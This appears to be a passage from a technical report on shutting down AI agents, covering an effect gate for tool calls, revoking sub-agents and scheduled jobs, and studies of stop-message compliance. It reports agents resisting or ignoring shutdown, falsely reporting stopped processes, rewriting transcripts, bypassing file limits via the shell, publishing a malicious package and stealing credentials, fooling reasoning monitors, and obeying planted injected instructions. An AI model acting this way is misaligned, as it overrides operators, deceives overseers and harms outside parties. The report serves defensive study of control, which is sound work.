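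Khan also looked for the pattern in τ-bench, a public test written by others in which agents handle simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude produced 431 replies with tool calls. Of these, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those 71 also included a look-up. GPT-4o put two consequential actions into one reply in nine of its 52 cases, and Claude never did. Both models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time.

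That habit may not hold for other work. On five tasks that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and telling colleagues about it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan chose those tasks to elicit simultaneous requests, so the result is little evidence of how common they are. An attacker can also provoke them. When a customer's ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless look-ups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

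No one has measured how often actions take effect during an approval pause in real deployments. Five of the bug reports concern approvals that ran in parallel, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding on another. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often. There is good evidence that the frameworks have this fault, but little so far that it causes harm.

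### Engines that record each finished step

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used durable-execution engine (a system built to carry long workflows through crashes). Temporal records the result of every finished activity, and after a restart it reads that result instead of repeating the work. An effect that happened before an approval therefore happened only once, even when Khan shut down the worker program and forced a new one to replay the whole history.

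The other faults remained. A parallel effect happened while the workflow waited for approval, and other effects happened after a cancellation and after a timeout. Temporal can tell an activity about a cancellation only when the activity sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. An activity that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and had no effect, while the same activity without them carried on. Temporal documents this behavior, so Khan does not count the result as a broken promise. The shop would still have to add heartbeats to every slow tool. Even then, a cancellation could arrive after a tool's last heartbeat but before its payment request.

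### An effect gate outside the framework

A framework could close the approval leak by making every action in a round wait until a person has decided on all of them. *Metis* (2026), a design for controlling agents' use of tools, does this within a batch of calls, settling every permission request before any permitted effect starts. This loses some speed, since an approved e-mail has to wait for an unrelated decision about a refund. The method also does nothing about an action that has already started when the stop order comes.

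Khan instead places the decision outside the framework. SoundGate is a small separate program that must admit each effect before it happens. The developer puts a wrapper of about 20 lines around each consequential tool. Before the tool acts, the wrapper submits three things to the gate: the name of the run, a key that identifies the effect, such as "refund for order 118", and whether the effect needs approval. The gate then goes through its checks in a fixed order:

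1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the effect.
2. If it has already released this effect in this run, it refuses the effect as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses it.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect.

The tool contacts the payment company only after the gate releases a refund. When a run is cancelled, the gate records the cancellation and drops everything it was holding for that run. The gate checks for cancellation before acting on an approval, so a late approval cannot bring back a dropped refund.

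At the shop, a stop could go like this.

| Time | What happens | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 9:59:55 | The agent requests a large refund for order 117 | Holds it for approval |
| 9:59:58 | A worker thread starts to look up order 118 | Nothing, since the thread has submitted nothing yet |
| 10:00:00 | The supervisor cancels the run | Puts up the fence and drops the refund for order 117 |
| 10:00:02 | The thread finishes its look-up and submits the refund for order 118 | Refuses it, because the run is cancelled |
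| 10:00:05 | A colleague who has not heard about the stop approves order 117 | Refuses it for the same reason |

The thread keeps running after the cancellation, as it did in the framework tests, but it never sends the payment request. The payment company's ten-minute delay also doesn't matter for refunds that go through the gate. If the shop can activate the fence within a second, the bound on residual refunds falls from 121 to about one.

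Khan connected the gate to all six frameworks without changing their code, and the gate blocked every violation from the earlier tests. In the live experiment, routing the same 1,200 runs through the gate cut leaks from 215 to zero. A hold applies only to the effect that the tool submitted. The agent continues its other work, including look-ups, so it may make plans from information that is out of date by the time someone decides on the hold.

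Protection against duplicates depends on the choice of keys. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the gate cannot recognise a repeated refund and will release it. If two different refunds share a key, the gate refuses the second, so a shop that uses only the order number as the key could not make two partial refunds on one order in the same run.

### Complete mediation

The gate can refuse only the effects that reach it, so every effect must pass through it. This requirement, called complete mediation, comes from the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to whatever it protects. Khan traces the idea to a 1972 report by J. P. Anderson for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must also be hard to tamper with and small enough for people to examine thoroughly, which is a reason to keep an effect gate out of the much larger framework.

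Wrapping tools individually does not guarantee complete mediation, because a developer may forget one. The forgotten tool works normally, so nobody notices until a stop fails to cover it. A program that searches the code for unwrapped tools can find some of them, but not those that the code selects while it runs. Models can also call tools that do not exist, as Llama did in 117 of 1,000 runs. If a harness passes such calls to a general-purpose tool that tries to carry them out, that tool needs a wrapper too.

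The operating system can make a tool that someone forgot to wrap fail visibly instead of bypassing the gate unnoticed. Khan ran the five Python frameworks in an environment whose only network connection led to the gate. Effects that went through the gate worked as before, and an unwrapped tool failed as soon as it tried to reach the outside. Tools can also act through files, shared memory or messages to other programs on the same machine. A stand-in tool got out by all three routes at first, but by none after Khan added a separate set of rules to block them.

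These blocks exist only on Linux, and the effects in most of the tests were harmless substitutes. At a real shop, a tool that can reach only the gate cannot reach the payment company, so the gate or a program beside it would have to forward each released refund. The blocks also cover only the machines where the shop installs them. The helper on another firm's server has its own copy of the payment key, so it can bypass the gate until someone revokes the key.

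### What the proofs cover

Khan proved that the gate's rules work in a mathematical model of its decision logic, and tested whether the running program matches the model.

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules hold when requests come one at a time? | Proof about the model | All 11 items verified |
| Do they hold for every order of events, with up to four runs of three effects each? | Exhaustive search of the model | No violation in about 75 million states |
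| Do they hold for any number of runs and effects? | Proof about the model | All 68 steps proved |
| Does the program give the same answers as the model? | 12 million random operations | No difference |
| Does the program work when two requests arrive together? | Exhaustive search of small cases on the real code | No failure in three scenarios |

The results in the first three rows are as certain as the model and the proof tools. The fourth is strong evidence but not a proof, because a fault could lie in a sequence that the tests never produced. An attempt to verify the program directly could not get past the programming language's standard library code. To check that the tests could fail, Khan deliberately broke the program in five ways, and the tests caught all five.

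The effort also found two real faults. An early version could release the same refund twice if a tool submitted it first with approval required and then without. The other fault let the gate record a refund as rejected after releasing it. A few hand-written tests would probably miss both errors.

All of these results concern what the gate must never do, so a gate that refused everything would satisfy them. They do not guarantee that anyone ever decides about a held refund. They also assume a sound compiler, operating system and disk, an honest approver whose secret key nobody has stolen, and complete mediation. Whoever deploys the gate has to establish complete mediation for each system.

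### Speed and failure of the gate

Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop tasks with the gate and 20 without it, to check that the gate lets legitimate work through. The gate released all 20 changes the agent submitted. It delayed them by a median of 1.1 milliseconds, and at most 3.3, in tasks that lasted more than 30 seconds. Twenty tasks are too few to show whether the gate affects the agent's success rate, which varied between runs anyway.

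One gate on an ordinary workstation handled up to 375,000 effects a second while keeping its records in memory. But a crash erases those records, including which runs someone has cancelled, so the gate might then release a late refund. The safer setting writes each decision to disk before answering, which reduces the maximum to about 12,000 effects a second with 128 tools connected. A single tool that waits for each answer gets through 124 a second, at about ten milliseconds each, which is still short compared with the time a payment takes. When Khan killed the gate in this setting and restarted it, the fences were still in place.

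The gate fails closed, so a broken gate halts all of the shop's refunds. Khan also tested a version with three copies of the gate. When one copy crashed, another took over within two seconds and still recognised a refund that the first had released. Putting the copies in distant data centres would slow the gate down. With a simulated ten-millisecond round trip between machines, a single tool got through only 26 effects a second. The proofs do not cover the software that keeps the copies in agreement.

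### Effects that the gate has already released

Cancelling a run cannot stop an effect that the gate has already released. Suppose the gate releases the refund for order 119 at 9:59:59, and the thread stalls for a minute before it contacts the payment company. The supervisor cancels the run at 10:00:00 and sees a confirmation, but the refund still goes out at 10:00:59. This breaks clause B4, even though the gate followed all its rules. Khan accepts that the gate cannot stop a payment once it has released it.

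The shop can narrow this gap in two ways. First, the program that forwards refunds can hold the payment key and send each request at the moment of release. A stalled thread then no longer matters, and only requests already on their way to the payment company can still go through. Second, the shop can delay the confirmation until every released action has reported an outcome, as the receipts in Zhu and Wang's protocol would allow. The supervisor then waits longer for the confirmation but can rely on it more.

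An action with several stages needs a separate decision for each stage. Many card payments, for example, first reserve the money and later collect it. The gate treats these steps as two effects, so a cancellation between them prevents the collection but leaves the customer's money reserved until somebody releases it.

After the stop, staff need to know which of the released effects happened, and they may not be able to tell from an error message. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, includes a warning for the model that a timeout or dropped connection does not mean an action failed. The request may have arrived even though the reply was lost. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists the two mistakes that can follow. The agent may repeat an action that had worked, or it may carry on as if a failed action had worked, for example by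 e-mailing the customer about a refund that never arrived.

Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The gate makes a similar check for duplicates, but the service's check also covers requests whose reply got lost. Of the four social networks in the test tools of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, only Mastodon honours such keys. Posts on Weibo can take three minutes to appear in a listing, so someone who checks immediately after a stop might conclude that a post had failed and publish it again.

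Staff also need a record of what happened, which preventing duplicates does not provide. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) injected ten kinds of fault into agents' tool calls on a single machine. Set-ups with stable keys and a receiving service that recognised them produced no duplicates in the cases compared. But without a ledger of attempted actions, some effects had no record linking them to the agent, and without a step that compared the ledger with the receiving system, some outcomes stayed unclear. The version with every safeguard handled about one-seventh as many operations as a version that let actions through when its checks failed. Khan measured much less overhead for admission alone, though the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. A shop could reserve the full set of safeguards for refunds and other payments, where it most needs to know after a stop what went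 out.

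## Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and effects on other people's systems

Before the stop order, the shop's agent may have started work that can run without the agent or the effect gate, such as a job scheduled for two in the morning. To stop this work, the shop has to know that it exists and who has the authority to carry it out.

### What can outlive the agent

| What is left | Who holds the authority | What the shop must cancel |
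|---|---|---|
| Helper agent | The helper, through its own key or a copy of the agent's | Its process, its key and its right to start more helpers |
| Background process | The user account under which it runs | The process and everything it has started |
| Scheduled job | The scheduler, which stores a credential for the job | The entry in the schedule and the stored credential |
| Queued message | The program that reads the queue | The message, or the program's permission to act on it |
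| Saved instruction | The next agent that reads it | The instruction and every copy of it |
| Credential passed to others | Anyone who has a copy | The credential, at the company that accepts it |

Queued messages are easy to overlook because another program acts on them with its own authority. Suppose the agent queues 20 refund requests at 9:59, and an accounting program reads the queue and pays the refunds with its own key. Revoking the agent's key at 10:00 does not stop these refunds, because the payment company sees only the accounting program's valid key. To stop them, the shop has to delete the messages or pause the accounting program.

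An agent that reads a saved instruction later may use its own authority to carry it out. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents in sealed environments: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. When an agent wrote a note to its memory file, all three products gave the note to the model again in the next session. Deleting the file did not remove every copy, because the earlier session's transcript still contained the text. A note such as "finish the refunds on this list" could therefore restart the work days after a stop.

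Background processes can survive even a command meant to stop them. Li and colleagues tried to stop background tasks five times in each product, with the same result every time:

- Claude Code reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running.
- Codex CLI stopped the task by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session.
- Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

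Claude Code's false report is worse than an error message because Claude Code also removes the entry staff would need to find the process. The operating system had also detached the process from the agent, so searching the agent's child processes would miss it. Codex CLI's result shows that developers can avoid the fault.

### Authority that helpers inherit

The easiest way to give a sub-agent authority is to let it use its parent's. In Li and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent could write files outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could, in all 45 runs. If a sub-agent also inherits the right to start sub-agents, the operator may have to find several generations of them to shut them all down.

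In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend passing on less authority at each step and warn that a revocation must interrupt work already under way. If a service checks a sub-agent's permission only at the start of a task, a sub-agent with an hour's worth of refunds to process can finish them all after its permission is revoked.

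Two designs extend a parent agent's revocation to its helpers. In *AgentCap* (2026), each helper's token is a restricted version of its parent's. A service that receives the token traces its delegations back to the original token and rejects the request if any of them has been revoked. It repeats this check for every request. In *xChk* (2026), when someone deletes a parent agent, the system revokes each of its descendants and their keys. This reaches only helpers that the system has recorded as descendants, whereas *AgentCap*'s check also catches unrecorded helpers if their tokens derive from the parent's.

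A helper can receive authority from more than one agent. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives it from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Similarly, the shop might have a helper that writes letters for both the refund agent and a warranty agent. If the shop revokes everything below the refund agent, the warranty letters stop too. *VERA* proposes revoking only the one delegation, which in the shop's case would let the helper keep the authority it received from the warranty agent. The shop would still have to remove the refund agent's unfinished letters from the helper's list.

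Zhu and Wang point out that revoking all of an agent's descendants can cut off agents that others share, while also missing a message or prepared payment that the agent has already handed to a system outside the known tree of descendants.

### Coordinated shutdown

Lu proposes that, while the agent is working normally, software outside its control should record every task it starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions for each. When the stop order comes, a shutdown controller uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If another agent has already acted on such an instruction, the controller may have to stop that agent's work too. An independent verifier then checks for anything still running. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes similar clean-up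 rules, plus closing open sessions and saving a final record for auditors.

The agent must not be able to change the record. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code and Codex CLI both rewrote their own transcripts after the testers switched off permission checks. A shutdown based on those transcripts could miss anything the agent had deleted from them.

One of Lu's examples shows why the order of the steps matters. A program may be set to start a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Killing the agent ends the signal and triggers the task, so the controller has to disable the task first. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement also has to take over before the agent stops. The heartbeat-bound credentials described earlier rely on the same kind of signal, but their authority is removed when the signal stops.

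Lu describes this method for test runs of AI systems but reports no trial of it. How much the order matters also depends on what the agent has started, as a worked example shows.

### Killing the parent or stopping new work first

Suppose the shop's agent, the parent, has three helpers, each paying one wrong refund every five seconds. The parent pays none itself, but it has added 200 wrong refunds to a file of 500 that a nightly job will pay at 2:00 with the accounting department's key.

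A restart program watches the parent, a common setup for servers that might crash. If the parent sends no signal for 30 seconds, the program starts a new parent, which reads a saved task list and immediately starts three new helpers. The shop can reach every machine involved and needs 20 seconds to stop each helper.

| Time | If the shop kills the parent first | If the shop stops new work first |
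|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Kills the parent | Removes the right to start helpers or schedule jobs |
| 10:00:10 | Still stopping the first helper | Has disabled the restart program and the nightly job |
| 10:00:20 | First helper stops | Still stopping the first helper |
| 10:00:30 | A new parent starts three new helpers | First helper stops |
| 10:00:40 | Second helper stops | Still stopping the second helper |
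| 10:00:50 | Still stopping the third helper | Second helper stops |
| 10:01:00 | Third helper stops | Still stopping the third helper |
| 10:01:10 | New helpers keep paying refunds | Third helper stops, and the shop kills the parent |

Killing the parent first stops each original helper ten seconds sooner, so together they pay 24 refunds instead of 30. But the new helpers pay 36 refunds a minute, so if the supervisor takes five minutes to notice them, they pay another 180, worth 7,200 euros. If the shop then kills the new parent first, the restart program will replace that one too.

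With either order, the shop has 16 hours to deal with the nightly job. Revoking the agent's key will not stop the job, because it uses the accounting department's key. A new parent, if one is running, may also put the wrong refunds back in the file after staff remove them.

Once no agent can start new work, the list of things to stop no longer grows, which matters most when helpers multiply nearly as fast as the shop can revoke them. But the parent runs for another 70 seconds. If it also paid a refund every five seconds, it would issue 14 more in that time, so the shop should block the parent's payments at the same time as it removes the right to start work.

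Removing the tool that starts helpers may not be enough if the agent can also run shell commands, which give it general access to the machine. Li and colleagues observed a similar problem with files. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the assigned folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The shop therefore has to remove the right to start helpers where shell commands cannot get around the removal, for instance from the agent's user account and its accounts with the scheduler and the cloud provider.

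### The cost of incomplete records

Suppose one of the three helpers is missing from the record. The supervisor stops the other two and sees that refunds are still going out. The missing helper is one of 50 tasks running under the shop's account, and nothing shows which one. Stopping all 50 would interrupt 49 unrelated tasks. If the supervisor searches for the right one instead, the helper keeps paying 12 refunds a minute, so a ten-minute search costs 4,800 euros. Lu acknowledges that a shutdown with incomplete records may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

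The nightly job has the same problem. If the file shows who added each refund, staff can remove the agent's 200 and pay the other 300. Otherwise, they must either hold back all 500 and make 300 honest customers wait, or pay all 500 and lose 8,000 euros on the wrong refunds.

Reid and colleagues suggest two safeguards that limit the damage even when the record of sub-agents is incomplete. One is a fixed lifespan for each agent, which, like a lease, limits how long an unrecorded sub-agent can run. The other is a cap on how many sub-agents can run at once and how fast they can make requests. The platform has to enforce both, because there may be nothing else to stop an agent that has lost its parent.

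A short lifespan also interrupts long tasks that are going well, and it doesn't stop a scheduled job. The schedule itself needs an expiry date, because the scheduler can start a new process each night after the previous one has ended.

### Where the operator's reach ends

So far the shop has been able to reach every machine involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how far one organisation's control extends. When one organisation governs all the agents, it can stop them itself. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each needs the others' cooperation. On the open internet, no central authority can order everyone to stop.

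#### A package on 15 outside systems

Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that an agent running its Claude Mythos 5 model reached the open internet by accident while being tested. The agent's task was a hacking exercise in which it had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's network. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

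The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

One of these systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The malicious code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up. The model then used those credentials to get into more of the company's systems. Anthropic added in September that it believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms examining new packages in isolated environments.

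Nobody ordered a stop during the run. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the agent's session later timed out while it was preparing another. Anthropic discovered the incident only in late July, when the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review the records of 141,006 test runs.

Even a perfect kill switch would have prevented only part of the harm. If someone had stopped the agent as soon as it published the package, the agent could not have used the stolen credentials or prepared another attack. But the package would have stayed on PyPI, and other systems could still have installed and run it without the agent.

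#### What remains possible

After that point, other people have to make most of the repairs:

- PyPI can take the package down, which prevents new downloads but does not remove the code from systems that have already installed it.
- The owners of those systems can remove the code and look for changes it made, if they know about it.
- The security company can revoke its stolen credentials, which otherwise remain usable by anyone who has them.

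Nobody can make the model, or anyone who later reads its records, forget the data it obtained. In another of the incidents, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded its user data in bulk and also deleted records. Only that company could restore the deleted records, and only if it had a backup.

An operator can still notify the owners and give them the evidence they need. Anthropic sent PyPI technical details that identify the attack, and on 27 July it notified the three organisations it had found to be affected. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and it has since notified all affected parties. Neither of the first two had detected the intrusion, so an operator's stop order may be useless to owners who don't know they have anything to clean up.

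The damage from the package was also limited by who happened to install it. Security firms routinely run unknown software in isolation. If ordinary programmers had installed it on their own computers, each might have had to find the malicious code and replace stolen passwords.

#### Why prevention matters more

Blocking one connection would have been enough before the model published the package, but afterwards a registry and the owners of up to 15 systems had to act. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In its first account, the company also says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner.

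In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be mainly operational failures. After further study, it concluded in September that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. This strengthens the case for isolation, because isolation does not depend on the model's judgement.

Monitoring is less certain. When Anthropic later tried new monitors on the incident records, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because they treated the model's claims that its environment was simulated as true. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught it reliably, but Anthropic tested them only after it knew what had gone wrong.

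### When an off switch still works

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper on extreme risks, argues that a simple off switch relies on people being able to recognise dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Once activity crosses organisations, the components may be out of reach. Stopping one component then ends the whole process only if the others depend on it or someone can stop them too. The package on PyPI did not depend on the agent that had published it, and PyPI, not Anthropic, could remove it.

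According to the paper, operators can in many settings stop a model that runs on known infrastructure by disconnecting it, revoking its permissions or shutting down its hardware. They can also keep control of activity spread over many machines if they isolate its parts, monitor them, and agree in advance who can order a stop and how to coordinate it. A separate backup can keep serving customers during a stop, but extra copies of the faulty agent give the operator more to find and shut down.

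Sienicki and Sienicki support their conditions with an argument rather than measurements, but the conditions are easy to apply to the shop. The shop's off switch can work if the shop has a record of every helper and job, can stop each of them, and has an agreement with the payment company to freeze refunds on request at any hour. An agent that can publish software or open accounts with new companies can move its work outside those arrangements, so the shop has to block such actions in advance.

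## Stop messages that depend on the model obeying

When the shop can't revoke an agent's authority, or can't do so for ten minutes, it can still send a stop message, which is text that asks the model to end its work. The message removes none of the agent's authority. The payment key still works, so the refunds end only if the model stops requesting them. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, uses one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for whether the agent and its sub-agents have shut down. These can differ because an agent can obey and still leave a sub-agent running.

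### Why operators still send them

A stop message can reach the model in the next round of its loop, often sooner than a revocation reaches every provider. It also lets the agent finish cleanly. For example, an agent halfway through updating an order can complete the update and report what it did, whereas a sudden revocation may leave the order half changed.

A stop message may also reach an agent that belongs to someone else. If a stranger's agent is copying customer data from the shop's website, the shop doesn't control the agent's credentials, but the agent reads what the website sends. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard form for such messages, modelled on the robots.txt files that websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away. Each message carries a fixed marker, a reason and an identification number, so a log can show when the server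 asked an agent to stop. Munirathinam describes the signal as a request, not a security control.

### A halt during a server check

In June 2026 Munirathinam tested whether running agents obey a request to stop. The first test used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 that are well behind current ones. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After the agent ran its first or second command, it received the request through one of two channels.

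| Where the halt appeared | Runs | Agent mentioned the halt | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of a command's output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| As a message in the conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An agent counted as stopped only if it issued no further commands. All 40 kept going, issuing about 2.5 more commands each, which was most of what remained of the check. These commands only read data, so they did no damage, but an agent issuing refunds might have paid two or three more.

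Agents noticed the halt when it arrived in the conversation, but they typically finished the check anyway and then mentioned the halt in their summary. An agent's acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped. The test is strict, since it treats an agent that wraps up with two harmless commands the same as one that disregards the halt. The task was also short, and a longer one might give different results.

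When the halt appeared in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. When the server displayed a notice forbidding automated access before the agent started work, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and Gemini in only 11. Whether a model withdraws before starting is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stop once it has begun.

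Munirathinam also tested a harness that searches every tool result for the halt marker and ends the loop when it finds one. On a mock task with six models, this harness stopped all 120 runs. Without it, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total. As Munirathinam says, the harness stopped every run by design, because the model gets no further turn once the marker is found. The harness turns the request into an enforced stop, but only for the loop it controls. Anyone who can place the marker in a tool result can also stop the agent.

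### Telling real stop orders from forged ones

A model has good reason to distrust some stop messages, because attackers can hide instructions in the files and web pages an agent reads. The harness in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model respond to a stop request by stopping, delaying, refusing, or verifying the operator's digital signature before it decides.

The October 2026 study inserts stop requests into recordings of agents at work. It uses 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they use a command line; and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with a coding agent. Testing seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording gave 63,000 planned tests.

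Biyani and colleagues count a registered stop reply as compliance, and a delay, a refusal or an attempt to continue the task as non-compliance. The harness blocked all task commands, so none could take effect after the stop message. A stop reply doesn't prove that a real process would have ended. Average non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

These averages leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench, these replies were more common than non-compliance. Such a reply causes no effect by itself, but a real harness might prompt the model again. The last two columns below come from smaller tests without the signature check. The test in the last column planted a false stop request in data the agent read.

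| Model | Stopped | Did not comply | Neither | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
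| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Models that can't verify requests tend either to obey forged ones or to ignore genuine ones. Gemini usually obeys the operator but also obeys most forgeries, while Fable 5 resists forgeries but ignores nearly a quarter of genuine requests. If the shop's agent obeyed any stop message, a hostile customer could easily switch it off.

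Verification did not guarantee compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the harness had confirmed the signature. Some of these agents may have meant to obey. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant replies that the researchers could classify, the agent accepted the stop but chose the "delay" command. Others gave priority to the task or to submitting nearly finished work, and a few treated a warning about the remaining budget as a reason to hurry. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found similar confusion in web agents, which often kept working from outdated assumptions after a user changed or withdrew a request.

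The study does not test whether an agent would try to prevent the request from being sent. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. A stop message warns such an agent, so the agent must not be able to interfere with the mechanism that removes its authority.

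### Stopping someone else's agent

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether a website can halt an agent whose user has given it a harmful task. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful prompts, such as requests to collect personal data. The stop text is on the second page the agent visits. A full halt counts only if the agent gives up when it first reads the text, before taking any harmful action. Stopping partway through the task counts separately.

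| Text on the page | Full halts, among runs that reached the text | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Text found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Hand-written command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The halt rates are averages over thirteen combinations of model and set-up. The last column, which comes from GPT-5.2 alone, shows that the texts also disrupt agents doing legitimate work. A shop that posted the hand-written command would turn away almost every customer's agent along with the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads.

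The best combination of text, model and set-up halted 98% of the runs that reached the text, but results varied widely. Telling the agent in its own instructions to ignore such texts cut the full-halt rate for the automatically found text on Grok-4.3 from 71% to 31%, so the method is weaker against people who expect it.

Rates on real websites should also be lower than these, because every agent in the test that hadn't already refused the task saw the text, while a real agent might never open the page that contains it. KILLBENCH ran each combination only once. It also did not score whether the harmful task succeeded, so its results don't show how much damage an agent did when it failed to halt.

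### When an agent has reason to obey

Even without a survival instinct, an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown if it expects shutdown to prevent it from reaching that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

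Suppose the shop's agent estimates that a refund has an 80% chance of gaining the shop 40 points and a 20% chance of losing it 100. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the supervisor always judges correctly, waiting for the supervisor's decision is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32, because the supervisor blocks the refund whenever it would do harm. The agent therefore does best by leaving the supervisor in control of the switch.

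If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 32 − 52p, which is better than acting as long as p is below about 38%. But if the agent assigns 100% probability to the refund being worth 40 points, any chance of a wrong decision makes waiting worse than acting. A confident agent with a fallible supervisor therefore has a reason to bypass the switch, even though its goal is to help.

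*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent that is too uncertain will defer so often that it becomes inefficient. The result also assumes that the agent's goal is to serve the person, which is what a worried operator would most like to establish.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In their example, a robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting them inside, but when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Because these interruptions reduce its reward, the robot may learn to stay inside. They prove that a method called Q-learning avoids this bias in the long run, because it values each step by the best action available next rather than the action the agent actually takes. The proof assumes a correct reward function, a finite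 environment in which the agent can always reach any situation from any other, and endless exploration. Interruptions in this model also override the agent's actions, so the result covers what an agent learns from enforced stops, not whether it obeys stop messages.

Thornley's 2024 shutdown theorems are less encouraging. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, they concern an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Two of Thornley's six assumptions are that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and that it cares only about the resulting outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these conditions, the agent will prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and cause it if it expects to do more good by being off. Some proposed solutions reject the assumption that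 the agent is indifferent to tampering.

These theorems concern agents that can affect whether the button gets pressed. The agents in *ShutdownMod* had no such opportunity, so their high compliance does not refute the theorems. No one has shown that today's language models meet the theorems' assumptions, so the theorems can't predict how often a particular model will resist.

### What a compliance rate can support

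Critics of stop messages argue that a compliance rate can't support a guarantee because it is an average over the prompts someone chose to test. *ShutdownMod* offers good evidence for this. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 2.3% of requests saying that its task had been cancelled and 27.5% of those announcing a production incident. An operator who relied on its overall failure rate of 11.7% would misjudge the risk in either situation. The study's error margins cover variation between tasks but not between wordings, and more tests with the same six wordings would not fix this.

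Compliance can also depend on whether the model recognises a test. When two other models rated how likely the recordings were to be tests, the Terminal-Bench recordings scored an average of 0.98 out of 1. The SWE-chat recordings scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use, so the SWE-chat results may be a better guide to ordinary work.

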